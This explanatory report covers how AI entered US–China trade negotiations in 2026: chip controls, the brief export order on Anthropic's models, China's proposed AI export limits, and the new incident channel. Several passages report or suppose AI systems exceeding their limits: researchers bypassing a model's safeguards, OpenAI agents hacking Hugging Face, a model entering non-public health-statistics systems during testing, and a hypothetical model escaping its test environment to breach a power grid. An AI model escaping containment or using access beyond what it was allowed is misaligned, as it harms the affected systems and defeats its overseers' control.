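# AI in US–China trade negotiations: chip controls, safety talks and whether to link them

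## What is being negotiated, and in which talks

The United States and China, the world's leading developers of artificial intelligence (AI), began in 2026 to discuss its dangers through the same officials who negotiate their trade. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent heads the American side and Vice-Premier He Lifeng the Chinese side. The United States still limits which AI chips China may buy. Officials and analysts disagree about whether to link chip controls and safety talks, so that a promise about AI safety could earn better access to chips, or a dispute over chips could halt work on safety.

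Several sets of meetings touch on AI. In the economic talks, Bessent and He meet regularly to discuss tariffs and trade and to manage the trade truce, a temporary suspension of tariffs and export restrictions that the two countries agreed in autumn 2025 and later extended. Since September 2026, a newer body, the Board of Trade, has negotiated tariff cuts on goods that neither side treats as strategic, which excludes advanced chips. The safety talks concern dangers from advanced AI, such as cyberattacks, weapons misuse and loss of human control. Officials met once on AI, in Geneva in 2024, and at their Beijing summit in May 2026, Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to open a new dialogue. Quartz (2026) reported that by July the plan was for Bessent to lead the American delegation in the safety talks too, although China wanted them to be technical rather than political.

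### Chips, rented compute and minerals

AI became a subject of trade negotiations because much of what goes into it crosses borders, starting with the chips that developers use to train and run their models. American companies, chiefly Nvidia and AMD, design the best chips, and TSMC makes them in Taiwan. Since October 2022, Washington has restricted sales to China of these chips and the machines that make them, and it has brought Japan and the Netherlands into the same policy. Paul Triolo, an analyst who opposes the controls, traces this history in The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*. Chinese developers depend on the American designs, but the American companies also want to sell to China, so in 2025 the Trump administration could demand 15 percent of the revenue from certain Nvidia and AMD chips in exchange for export licences. Just Security's *Export Controls and U.S. Trade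 Policy* recounts this demand.

Companies also sell compute, the processing power that chips supply, by the hour. A Chinese developer can rent it from a data centre in a third country without ever receiving the chips, and a rule that covers only shipments to China does not stop this remote access. The Biden administration tried to close the gap in its last days with the AI diffusion rule, which limited how many advanced chips exporters could send to particular countries. The Trump administration withdrew that rule in May 2025. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) reports that members of Congress now want limits on who may use US technology in third-country data centres. Triolo doubts the military case for such limits, arguing that no government would let its defence companies send sensitive data to a foreign cloud. That may be right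 about military use, but it does not address the separate worry that a civilian company could use rented chips to train frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time.

China has a stake in rented compute too. In October 2026 its Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) proposed export limits on 23 AI technologies, some of them for building computing clusters. But a spokesperson promised automatic licences where Chinese companies build and run their own computing centres abroad (*商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问*, ifeng, 2026).

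The United States, in turn, depends on China for minerals. China dominates the world market for rare earths, metals used to make chips, cars and weapons. It requires licences to export strategic minerals, which it classes as "dual-use items", meaning goods with both civilian and military uses. Beijing used this position against American tariffs in the 2025 rare-earth dispute. *中国出口管制的常态化演进* (蒋, 熊 and 时, 2026), by three lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun, describes 2025 as a year of more detailed rules on strategic minerals and much more frequent use of control lists and countermeasures. China has continued to use such measures during the truce. On 22 June 2026 its commerce ministry (MOFCOM) barred exports of dual-use items to 10 American entities, according to China Daily's *China adds 10 US entities to export control list* (2026). Two days later the ministry issued a notice on how it would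 handle tip-offs about breaches of the mineral controls (MOFCOM, 2026).

### The models themselves

A developer can offer a model abroad in two ways. It can publish the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) for anyone to download and run, or it can keep them on its own servers and charge for use over the internet. The leading American companies mostly sell access, while Chinese developers have published many of their models and won users around the world with low prices.

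In June 2026 the US government treated access to an AI model as an export. On 9 June Anthropic, an American developer, released two versions of one underlying model. Claude Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of partners for defending computer systems. On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using either model. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order applied even to the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

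Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got the model to identify software flaws. Anthropic disputed how much this mattered, reporting in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several weaker models could find the same flaws, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but if it holds, the order denied foreigners a capability that a Chinese company already offered, at least for the reported flaws. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce under secretary in charge of export controls, later told Congress that the department had acted on its own evaluation of the risks.

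Lutnick lifted the order in stages. On 26 June he allowed a list of trusted organisations to use Mythos without a licence, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's own (quoted in Reddie, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, 2026). On 30 June he sent a letter dropping the licence requirement for both models (quoted in Cyber Security News, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026). Fable returned to users worldwide the next day. A week later, only some "trusted" American organisations had Mythos, and most foreigners still could not use it. Anthropic was still working with the government on wider access.

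By then, Chinese officials were considering their own limits on foreign access to the country's most advanced models. Three unnamed people told Reuters that MOFCOM had led meetings on the subject with Alibaba, ByteDance, Z.ai and other companies (*Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models*, The Straits Times, 2026). Two of them said the authorities feared that Washington might use Mythos against Chinese interests. The limits discussed covered both open and closed models, but might apply only to future ones, and it was unclear whether they would take effect.

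On 16 October, MOFCOM and the science ministry formally proposed adding 40 technologies, including the 23 in AI, to China's catalogue of prohibited and restricted exports. *China implements 'necessary' restrictions on AI, chips and solar power exports* (Chan, 2026) reports that the draft would restrict exports of models with 2 trillion or more parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max both exceed that size. The draft would also ban the export of core technology from models trained on sensitive national data.

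Open publication would face looser rules. The draft does not cover technology that is already public, and the spokesperson promised automatic licences for new open-source releases. Under those terms, a Chinese company could still publish a very large model, but the ministry would know beforehand.

One part of the package took effect at once. *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), a joint announcement by MOFCOM and the science ministry, requires exporters of the listed technologies to register before they sell the technology, license it for use abroad or pass control of it to a foreign owner. These categories seem to fit the transfer of a model to a foreign company better than an ordinary customer's use of a chatbot, which Lutnick's order plainly covered.

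### How an export control works

An export control covers a named technology, buyer or destination. An exporter checks its product and customer against the control. If the control applies, the exporter requests a licence, stating what it wants to send, to whom and for what use. Officials then approve the application, with or without conditions, or refuse it.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that Kessler runs, administers the rules and issues the licences. The State, Defense and Energy departments review applications. BIS also keeps the Entity List, a blacklist of foreign organisations that face special licence requirements. S&P Global (2026), citing figures from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, reported that BIS had added no one to the list between October 2025 and July 2026, the longest gap since 2008.

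BIS can also impose a licence requirement without a public rule, by sending a single company a private "is-informed" letter. Heal Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5* reports that Lutnick sent Anthropic such a letter under a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies. Kessler told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that these letters need no sign-off from the other departments. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected that the administration was making major policy through private letters instead of rules that apply equally to everyone.

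US export rules are hard to apply to AI models. They treat giving controlled technology to a foreign national as a "deemed export", even if nothing leaves the country. Reddie considers it debatable whether that covers a person who merely uses a model on an American server. R Street's *The Fable Fiasco* objects on practical grounds, arguing that controls work only at physical chokepoints, where inspectors can track goods by serial number, and that software has no such chokepoints. This argument is persuasive for weights that anyone can download but weaker for a model that runs only on its developer's machines, since Anthropic had shut off both of its models by midnight on the day of the order. The problem was that the company could not cut off foreigners alone.

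In Beijing, MOFCOM holds the corresponding powers. For goods, including minerals, its *2026 年度《两用物项和技术进出口许可证管理目录》* (2025) lists the dual-use items that need a licence. Customs officers release a shipment only after verifying the licence, according to a guide for exporters from Zhongshen. For technology, MOFCOM and the science ministry use a separate catalogue. Exporters may send restricted technologies abroad if they comply with its rules, but they may not export prohibited ones. The October draft would put 14 of its 40 technologies in the prohibited class, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026).

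This division of labour matters for the talks because Bessent negotiates with He but does not issue the licences. In May 2025, as the two sides were settling a tariff truce in Geneva, the Commerce Department warned that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips anywhere in the world broke American rules. The warning infuriated Beijing, and Just Security could not establish whether the American negotiators had known it was coming.

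### What each concession costs

A government that cuts a tariff, or tax on imports, gives up revenue and exposes some of its own producers to competition, but it can restore the tariff as easily as it cut it. On 10 October 2025, Trump announced a 100 percent tariff on all Chinese goods from 1 November, then signalled that he was willing to negotiate.

The harm from easing an export control is harder to estimate, since a rival may gain a capability it lacked. Whether the easing can be reversed depends on what has already been transferred. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reported that Lutnick reserved the power to reimpose controls on Anthropic's models if the company broke its undertakings or circumstances changed. That power is effective because the models run on servers that Anthropic can close to users. A new rule would not bring back chips from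 a Chinese data centre, or weights that people have downloaded. Permission to rent compute is therefore easier to withdraw than a completed sale of the same chips is to reverse, although whatever the customer trained in the meantime remains.

A government may find it easy to promise to test its frontier models, or to use the incident channel, the agreed line of communication through which either side could tell the other about a serious AI incident. Keeping the promise may be harder if testing delays a product or a warning reveals a weakness. The government could also stop testing or stay silent about an accident, and the other side may not find out. Anyone who trades chips for safety has to account for this, because the side receiving chips can count them, while the side receiving safety commitments has no comparable way to check what happens inside a foreign laboratory.

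Some commitments avoid the difficulty because neither side has to give anything up to make them. In 2024 Xi and President Joe Biden both affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. MacCarthy and Schonander observe that neither government's restraint depended on the other's; the two sides negotiated only the timing and setting of the announcement.

### Three forms of linkage

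Linkage in a negotiation means making progress on one issue a condition for progress on another. In arguments about AI, people use the word for three practices, and a person can sensibly favour one and oppose the others.

The loosest form of linkage is to discuss two issues in the same talks. Bessent's role in both the economic talks and the safety talks is an example. This is linkage only in a weak sense, because neither side has to concede anything, but it makes a bargain easier to propose.

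A chips-for-safety exchange would go further, with the United States easing its chip controls and China accepting AI safety commitments. MacCarthy and Schonander reject one version, in which China would get more powerful chips in return for constraining its open-source models. They want officials to exchange technical methods and leave export controls out of the talks.

A government can also threaten to withhold something on one issue until the other side makes concessions on another. Shortly before trade talks in June 2025, Washington restricted exports to China of chip-design software and of ethane, a gas that China could buy elsewhere and that has little to do with weapons. Just Security describes these controls as a plain attempt to gain leverage. China then pledged more regular mineral exports, and the United States lifted the restrictions it had imposed days earlier. Withholding often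 ends in a trade like this, so the two can be hard to separate in practice. In AI safety, a government might threaten to cancel meetings until chip rules change. This would be an odd threat, since the government that cancelled would also lose any warnings it hoped to receive.

### Main events, October 2022 to November 2026

- October 2022: The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China.
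- May 2024: American and Chinese officials meet in Geneva to discuss AI.
- April 2025: Washington bans sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China, and Beijing restricts rare-earth exports.
- Autumn 2025: The two governments agree the trade truce.
- May 2026: Trump and Xi agree in Beijing to open a government dialogue on AI.
- June 2026: Washington restricts foreign access to Fable and Mythos on the 12th and lifts the order on the 30th.
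- October 2026: China proposes export limits on 23 AI technologies and requires exporters to register.
- November 2026: Public comment on the Chinese proposal closes on the 15th.

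## What the two governments agreed on AI in 2026

In September 2026 the American and Chinese governments both announced that they would hold a dialogue on AI and set up an incident channel. In November Bessent said Trump and Xi had also reached an understanding that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI. The published wording on these points is a few sentences long, and the two governments have often given different accounts of what was agreed.

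### Beijing, 13–15 May

During Trump's visit to Beijing, Bessent told CNBC that the two delegations were discussing guardrails for AI and would set up a protocol. Lawder (2026) reported in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* that the protocol would contain best practices for keeping non-state actors from exploiting the strongest models. American officials feared that criminals and terrorists could use these models to disrupt markets and the financial system.

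Those fears came largely from Mythos, an Anthropic model that preceded Mythos 5, which Washington restricted in June. Mythos had exposed serious weaknesses in software that banks and other companies were rushing to fix. The Treasury was working with the 11 largest American banks on their repairs, and Bessent expected similar jumps in ability from Google and OpenAI. Criminal hacking is easier for rival governments to discuss than most subjects, because a group that can break into an American bank can probably break into a Chinese one, and neither government has to accuse the other of anything.

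Bessent attributed China's interest to its being behind in AI. He doubted that the two countries would be discussing AI if China were ahead, and he called it "of utmost importance" that the United States keep its lead. He also wanted to start from American practices and values and then "roll those out to the world". Beijing was unlikely to sign a protocol on those terms, and the AI results that the two governments announced in September do not mention the protocol.

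It was also unclear after the Beijing summit how firmly the two sides had committed to a dialogue. They had discussed an official one, but *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reported that they had not formalised it. A Chinese assessment by Fudan University (2026), published ten days after the summit, described a modest gain, saying the meeting had helped bring AI "into a more pragmatic framework for bilateral strategic dialogue".

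Both governments spoke of building a relationship of "strategic stability", a phrase near the top of the White House's summary, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026). Their accounts differed on the details, even on trade. *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, an analysis from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, points out that the White House named rare earths as a concern while China's main official summary of the meeting did not.

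The presidents also set up the Board of Trade in Beijing. The Council on Foreign Relations analysis describes it as "a management device" for bargaining over farm goods, energy and consumer products, and says AI, advanced chips and export controls were left "outside the room". Reuters nonetheless reported during the visit that Washington had cleared about 10 Chinese companies to buy the H200, Nvidia's second most powerful chip. Bessent said he knew nothing about the approvals and that such decisions were up to the Commerce Department.

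### Manhattan, 20 September

Bessent and He met again at JPMorgan's headquarters in New York, four days before Xi's visit to the White House. Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, and Li Chenggang, a Chinese trade negotiator, joined them.

Relations between the two governments had worsened over the summer. On 8 September, three American agencies had accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models by training on their output, a practice called distillation. The agencies said the Chinese government probably knew. Beijing called the accusation groundless.

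Bessent nevertheless proposed that each government notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). He presented this as a line of communication and nothing like a treaty. He told reporters that the two countries needed "a shared vision of common goals and common threats", and compared AI with other cross-border activities in which openness helps (Sedensky, 2026, *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*).

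Greer said the talks excluded export controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment. Stanciuc noted that Beijing had pressed for reopening those controls more consistently than for anything else. The United States was therefore asking for cooperation on safety without offering the concession China most wanted.

The Chinese accounts gave less detail. Li called the talks "not bad" and confirmed that AI had come up. Xinhua, the state news agency, listed AI-related issues among the subjects but did not mention the American proposal. China Daily ran the Xinhua report under the headline *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Bessent told reporters that the two sides now had a dialogue and might meet again in about two months, but they had not fixed a date, place or format.

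On 24 September China's commerce ministry went further, with its spokesperson, He Yadong, saying that the two sides had held their first AI dialogue under the economic and trade consultation mechanism (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Officials had already discussed AI in Geneva in 2024, so "first" can only mean the first within the economic talks. The ministry also promised to stay in close contact on follow-up work under the same mechanism. In July China had wanted technical rather than political safety talks, but by September its commerce ministry was publicly counting AI as part of a trade round. The promised follow-up covered the whole round, so it does not necessarily place every AI meeting within the trade talks.

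### Washington, 23–25 September

A few hours before he met Xi on 24 September, Trump wrote on social media that AI was "a big topic of discussion" but that he wanted to leave it "exactly where it is", and added that China took the same position. The post used "super intelligence (SI)", his preferred term because he thinks "artificial" makes intelligence sound fake.

China published the first official account of the 90-minute meeting, which *'Always under human control'* (Stan, 2026) quotes at length. According to that account, Xi told Trump that the two countries could continue their dialogue, exchange views on risks and benefits, and jointly prevent the misuse of AI, which "must be kept under human control". Xi also wanted them to "draw on each other's strengths, not guard against each other". Bessent, by contrast, had said in May that China was talking because it was behind. According to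 the Chinese account, Trump agreed that the two countries should maintain dialogue and strengthen cooperation on AI.

The White House had not published a readout by the next morning, so the only official record of Trump's private remarks at that point was Chinese. Trump's public and reported remarks are compatible if "exactly where it is" meant no new rules for American companies, because talking to China about risks would not require any.

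Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) wrote in *Before the first AI crisis* on 25 September that the summit had ended without a formal AI agreement. The results both governments published on 26 September hardly change that judgement, since they are short announcements that leave the working details for later. The American version is in the White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The Chinese version is in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026).

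| | White House | Xinhua |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | A dialogue on artificial intelligence |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | To exchange views on risks and benefits |
| Next meeting | "By November 2026" | In November |
| Incident channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI-related incidents" |

The two versions agree on substance but use different names for the technology. The White House said that both leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", but the Chinese text kept the older term. The difference is harmless if Trump's phrase is only a new label for AI. It could matter later if American officials took "SI" to mean only the most advanced systems, because the channel would then cover fewer incidents under the American reading than under the Chinese one.

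Soon afterwards, Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, said that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026). The American position thus allows warnings and exchanges of views but leaves little room for binding rules. The two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

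In the same fact sheet, the White House announced that the Board of Trade had begun work and had agreed on recommendations for lower tariffs on $30 billion of non-sensitive goods in each direction. Recommendations are weaker than tariff cuts, and officials were still discussing which goods to include when Greer spoke in Manhattan a few days earlier. He mentioned consumer and farm goods, energy products and medical devices as candidates. A new working group would deal with barriers to farm trade, and a separate Board of Investment would discuss access for American companies in China and more predictable treatment of Chinese companies in the United States.

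China also planned to import at least 10 million metric tons of American coal in both 2027 and 2028. The White House reported only that the two countries were still working on American shortages of rare earths and aimed to return shipments to "appropriate levels". The trade truce and China's suspension of its rare-earth controls had both been due to expire on 10 November. The leaders' meetings produced an extension of the truce to 10 January 2027.

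None of the reported AI terms depends on a tariff cut or a coal purchase. In public, at least, the AI and trade terms were only loosely linked. The same officials had prepared the AI channel and the $30 billion pledge, and Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree* (2026) put both in one headline.

### Did the November round take place?

On 10 November, Secretary of State Marco Rubio told reporters that American and Chinese officials had discussed AI safeguards "at a technical level", but said "We don't have anything to announce on it." Each side had heard the other's views, and the matter was "still a work in progress", according to Prokerala's *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio* (2026).

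Bessent sounded more hopeful that evening in New York, where he told the non-profit National Committee on U.S.-China Relations that the coming leaders' meeting in Shenzhen would advance the new dialogue. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement "firmly in command". He also confirmed the plan for a direct channel. His remarks are consistent with Rubio's, which were about results rather than plans.

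The planned subjects come from the American side. China's public summary of the September agreement did not list testing or human authority as areas of work, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*. Xinhua's report of Bessent's speech, *U.S. officials, experts urge continued efforts toward steady, constructive relations with China* (Shi and Liu, 2026), covered the dialogue and its purpose but left out the testing exchange and the warning channel. That may be only because it was a short article about a gala dinner.

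It is unclear whether a separate November round took place. As of 17 November, the governments had not announced a date. A week later, after the Shenzhen summit, a photo caption in Abiri's (2026) Caixin article *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* still described the next dialogue as set for November. Officials may have met without publicity, as Rubio's remark suggests they had done before, or they may count the leaders' meeting as the round. When the White House published its September text, The Korea Times took the November date to mean the Shenzhen summit. If so, the two sides kept to their timetable, but the specialists who would have to compare testing methods may not have met.

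### Shenzhen, 19 November

Trump and Xi met for about an hour alongside the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit, three days after the US Commerce Department tightened its rules on advanced chips and remote access. The two leaders were warm in public. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes hand-holding and a brief hug, and Xi spoke of managing differences and building on recent progress.

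Bessent described the main AI result on CNBC the next day. He said the two presidents wanted to keep humans involved in "any military decisions that SI makes" and did not want AI to act autonomously in "major military actions". He counted this among the trip's major achievements, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

Those phrases describe two different commitments. A promise about "any" military decision would cover a drone choosing its target or a ship's defences firing at an incoming missile, where a person may have only seconds to intervene. A promise about "major" actions would cover only something like the start of an offensive. Later in the interview Bessent again used the narrower version, "major military operation". The presidents probably meant something closer to that, since armed forces would find the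 broad version very hard to keep.

It is also unclear whether China would describe the understanding the same way. The report relies on Bessent's account and quotes no joint text. China's September readout says AI must remain under human control, but that sentence covers AI in general and does not mention military decisions. Beijing could accept the understanding and still disagree with Washington about what counts as a major operation, or how much a person has to do to be "involved".

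Biden and Xi's November 2024 statement on nuclear weapons is narrower and more precise than Bessent's formula. It requires human control over the decision to use them, which very few people in either country can make. Bessent's formula covers far more of what an army does but requires only human involvement. An officer who approves a long list of targets in a few minutes because a program recommended them is involved but hardly in control. If Beijing shares Bessent's account, the Shenzhen understanding extends the 2024 principle to conventional war but weakens it.

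Neither government can inspect the other's command systems to see whether a person made a given decision. But each has its own reasons to keep humans in charge, since neither side's generals want software to start a war by mistake. Bessent made a similar point when he said the understanding had "nothing to do with competition". In the same interview, he argued that American laboratories must stay ahead because that is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks.

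Trade talks moved slowly. Officials held the first Board of Trade meeting by video on 13 November, but the administration had warned before the trip that the two sides would not reach agreement on the tariff lists in Shenzhen. China's proposed cuts include some farm commodities, and the American ones cover mostly consumer goods. Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026) reports that in the speech on 10 November, Bessent described the September result as a consensus to "identify" goods for better tariff treatment. Ten days later, the two sides still had not settled the cuts. That work and the future of the truce appeared to be left for the December meeting in Miami.

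George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, told Ng that farm trade is easier to advance than AI and chips, and that the two sides may want to start there to build trust. Yet by late November they had not finished the easier trade deal either.

### How the incident channel might work

Both governments have announced the channel, which confirms that they agreed to it, but it may not be running yet. In November, Bessent described it as still to be established and gave no start date, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents*.

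To see what remains open, suppose an American company is training a model to find weaknesses in software. The model escapes its test environment, reaches the internet and breaks into a Chinese electricity company's network. The developer notices a few hours later. By then, engineers in China have seen an intrusion from the United States but do not know whether a criminal, an intelligence agency or a runaway program is behind it.

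Parts of this have happened. In July 2026 a group of about 700 OpenAI agents (AI programs that carry out tasks on their own) hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. OpenAI has also disclosed that in June, during internal training and testing, one of its models entered non-public parts of a statistics service run for Medicare, Australia's public health insurer. The company found no evidence that the model had accessed individual patients' records.

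The public documents do not define what would trigger a notice. In Manhattan, the American side proposed that notices cover incidents that threaten national security. Stan noted that the White House fact sheet did not define an incident, and Xinhua's text did not either. In November, Bessent spoke of serious incidents involving a country's own models. The break-in at the electricity company would meet any of these descriptions.

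The Australian case is harder because an American model entered a third country's system and harmed nobody in China. Beijing might still want to know that such a model had escaped its tests. Criminals could also download the weights of a Chinese model and use them to rob an American bank, which is close to the danger Bessent raised in May. The Chinese government might be the last to hear of such an incident, and the published wording leaves unclear whether the channel covers it.

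Bessent has said publicly that one government would notify the other, but neither side has said which office would staff the line. The Treasury and the Chinese vice-premier's staff negotiated the arrangement, but a finance ministry is an odd choice to take overnight emergency calls about a power grid. Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University in Beijing, wants each side to specify contact points, classes of incident and emergency procedures in advance.

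The announcements cover communication between the two governments but not what companies must report to them. In the invented case, the developer knows first, and the government can warn Beijing only after the company has told it. Manoj Harjani, who studies AI governance at the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore, told Lim and Kok that the private sector was a key element missing from the proposal.

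No public document specifies what the notice would contain. The Chinese side would want to know which systems the model had reached and whether it was still active, and above all would want assurance that nobody had ordered the attack. It would also want the technical details needed to shut the model out. The American side might hesitate to send those, since describing the weakness the model used could help Chinese hackers exploit it elsewhere. Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, a think tank, has suggested starting with limited technical information that reveals nothing sensitive. That could be enough to establish that an accident had happened but too little to help the electricity company's engineers.

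The two governments have also not settled what happens after one sends the other a notice. The government that receives it has to decide whether to believe it, since a state that had attacked deliberately could call the attack an accident. The two sides have not published any rule about confirming receipt, sharing evidence afterwards or holding back a response while they check the facts. Christopher LaRoche, in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, cited the crisis contacts between Washington and Moscow during the Cold War as an example of such communication. He warned that the United States and China lack shared criteria for giving notice and a common understanding of how to respond, so one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

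Sun argues that the channel can work without strategic trust, because each side only has to accept that both are vulnerable. Harjani agrees that it could easily be set up but doubts whether the two governments would use it effectively. Earlier lines of communication give some reason for doubt. In 1999, after American planes accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts.

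## The case for handling AI in the economic talks

Both governments have put AI into the economic talks, though neither has published a full argument for doing so. An unnamed senior American official gave a practical reason in Curi and Caputo's *U.S. open to discuss AI "shared risks" with China, Bessent says* (2026): Bessent and Greer are already "the point guys on China". The rest of the case comes from scattered remarks, mostly Bessent's. The officials in the economic talks already meet regularly, report to their presidents and have a say over tariffs and licences. AI-enabled attacks threaten banks and other businesses that economic officials know well. Companies in both countries also want rules they can plan around.

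### Who sits at the table

In June Bessent told the Economic Club of New York that he was "one of the point people on our AI policy" and "the point person" on the economic relationship with China, according to Seth's *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says* (2026). His department runs financial sanctions, restricts American investment in Chinese AI and chip companies, and leads federal work to protect banks from cyberattacks. Greer's office negotiates trade agreements and can impose tariffs on countries whose practices it judges unfair. With Trump's approval, the two men can offer China lower tariffs and easier investment.

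Bessent and Greer cannot offer chips on their own authority, because Lutnick's Commerce Department issues the export licences. Lutnick joined them for the London talks in June 2025, when export restrictions were part of the bargain. Greer said chip controls were excluded from the Manhattan talks in September 2026, and Xinhua's *China, U.S. have candid, in-depth, constructive exchanges during consultations* (2026) lists only him and Bessent on the American side. Bessent had also said that the Treasury and Lutnick differed on chip restrictions. He played down those differences after the Shenzhen summit, when AsiaOne quoted him as saying that officials were "all committed to following President Trump's instructions". If so, only Trump can make a promise on chips that binds both departments.

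Rubio's State Department reviews licence applications and handles ordinary diplomacy with Beijing, but it does not lead on AI.

He Lifeng has broader authority than Bessent. Global Times calls him China's lead person for economic and trade affairs with the United States, and as a vice-premier he outranks the ministers who would have to carry out an agreement. Li Chenggang, who negotiates under him, comes from the commerce ministry, which licenses mineral exports and has proposed limits on exports of large AI models. The Chinese team can therefore discuss China's export controls with the responsible ministry present, while the American team has to consult another department about US controls.

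China's finance ministry matters mainly for tariffs, because it houses the office of the commission that sets them. One of its vice-ministers, Liao Min, accompanied He in the 2025 talks. The foreign ministry usually speaks for China on AI diplomacy and announced the September agreement on a dialogue. One of its vice-ministers, Ma Zhaoxu, met senior American officials in July, according to China Daily's *Vice-foreign minister visits US, meets senior officials* (2026). The ministry's role in the AI discussion in Manhattan is unclear. In July, Quartz reported that Beijing would spend the next month deciding which ministries to send.

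### Regular meetings and the leaders' attention

The two governments held an AI dialogue in Geneva in 2024 but never held another session. The Manhattan meeting was the eighth round of economic talks, and Bessent and He also speak between rounds. In July they discussed the Board of Trade and the Board of Investment, according to Axios' *Bessent sets stage for Xi visit in high-level China talk* (2026). A person familiar with the talks complained to Axios that China had adopted measures creating new risks for American companies, but the two men still met in September.

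Frequent summits also help, because each one gives officials a deadline to have something to show. Trump and Xi planned four meetings in 2026, which Bessent called a historic number in his November speech, Newsroom America reports. The incident channel went from Bessent's proposal to announcements by both governments in six days. Officials in a separate AI body might have taken months to put the same idea in front of the two presidents.

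Bessent treated trade and AI as part of the same work. He called the Manhattan meeting a "very successful engagement with the Chinese on trade and AI" (quoted in Mueller's *US, Chinese officials talk trade, AI ahead of Xi visit*, 2026) and said the two sides had picked up where they left off in Beijing.

But a busy schedule does not guarantee time for AI. The Manhattan talks were due to last one day, with possible meetings of lower-ranking officials the next. They also had to cover rare earths and the trade truce, according to The Straits Times' *US Treasury’s Bessent and China’s He Lifeng meet ahead of Trump-Xi summit* (2026). Xinhua's readout mentions AI only in its last sentence. If no separate AI round took place in November, the economic talks have so far included one confirmed meeting on AI under Trump, the same number as the Geneva dialogue produced under Biden.

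### Banks, businesses and the models they use

The danger that brought AI back onto the agenda was partly financial. On 24 April, a Treasury official told the press that the Beijing summit would cover AI safety and threats from non-state actors, according to *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*, a Chinese analyst's essay on Geopolitechs. The Treasury was then helping the largest American banks repair the flaws that Mythos had exposed. Lawder reports that Bessent told CNBC the department would do the same with regional and community banks.

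Criminals could use an AI model to find a flaw in software that many banks share. If they attacked one bank and it stopped making payments, banks abroad that were expecting the money would run short. Finance officials deal with failures that spread this way, whatever the cause, and they know whom to call. Sources told Curi and Caputo that companies and critical infrastructure operators trust Bessent, who had helped ease a dispute between Anthropic and the administration. That trust could help the incident channel, which depends on companies reporting their accidents.

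The argument is weaker for dangers outside finance. The Treasury has less to do with power stations than with banks, and almost nothing to do with biological weapons or military command. Yet Bessent presented human involvement in military decisions as the main AI result from Shenzhen. Neither Bessent nor He Lifeng commands any forces, so although the presidents can agree on such a principle through any channel, defence officials would have to put it into practice.

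AI models are also products, which is a stronger reason than the banks for handling AI in the economic talks. Before the Manhattan meeting, Bessent said he expected to discuss both "open and closed weight models". Quartz had reported in July that Washington was considering limits on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models, while Beijing was considering limits on foreign access to its best ones. An American company that has built its customer service on a Chinese model would want to know whether it can still use that model next year. Either country's limits could serve safety, but they could also protect domestic companies or hurt foreign rivals, so officials who discussed only the danger or only the market would miss part of the dispute.

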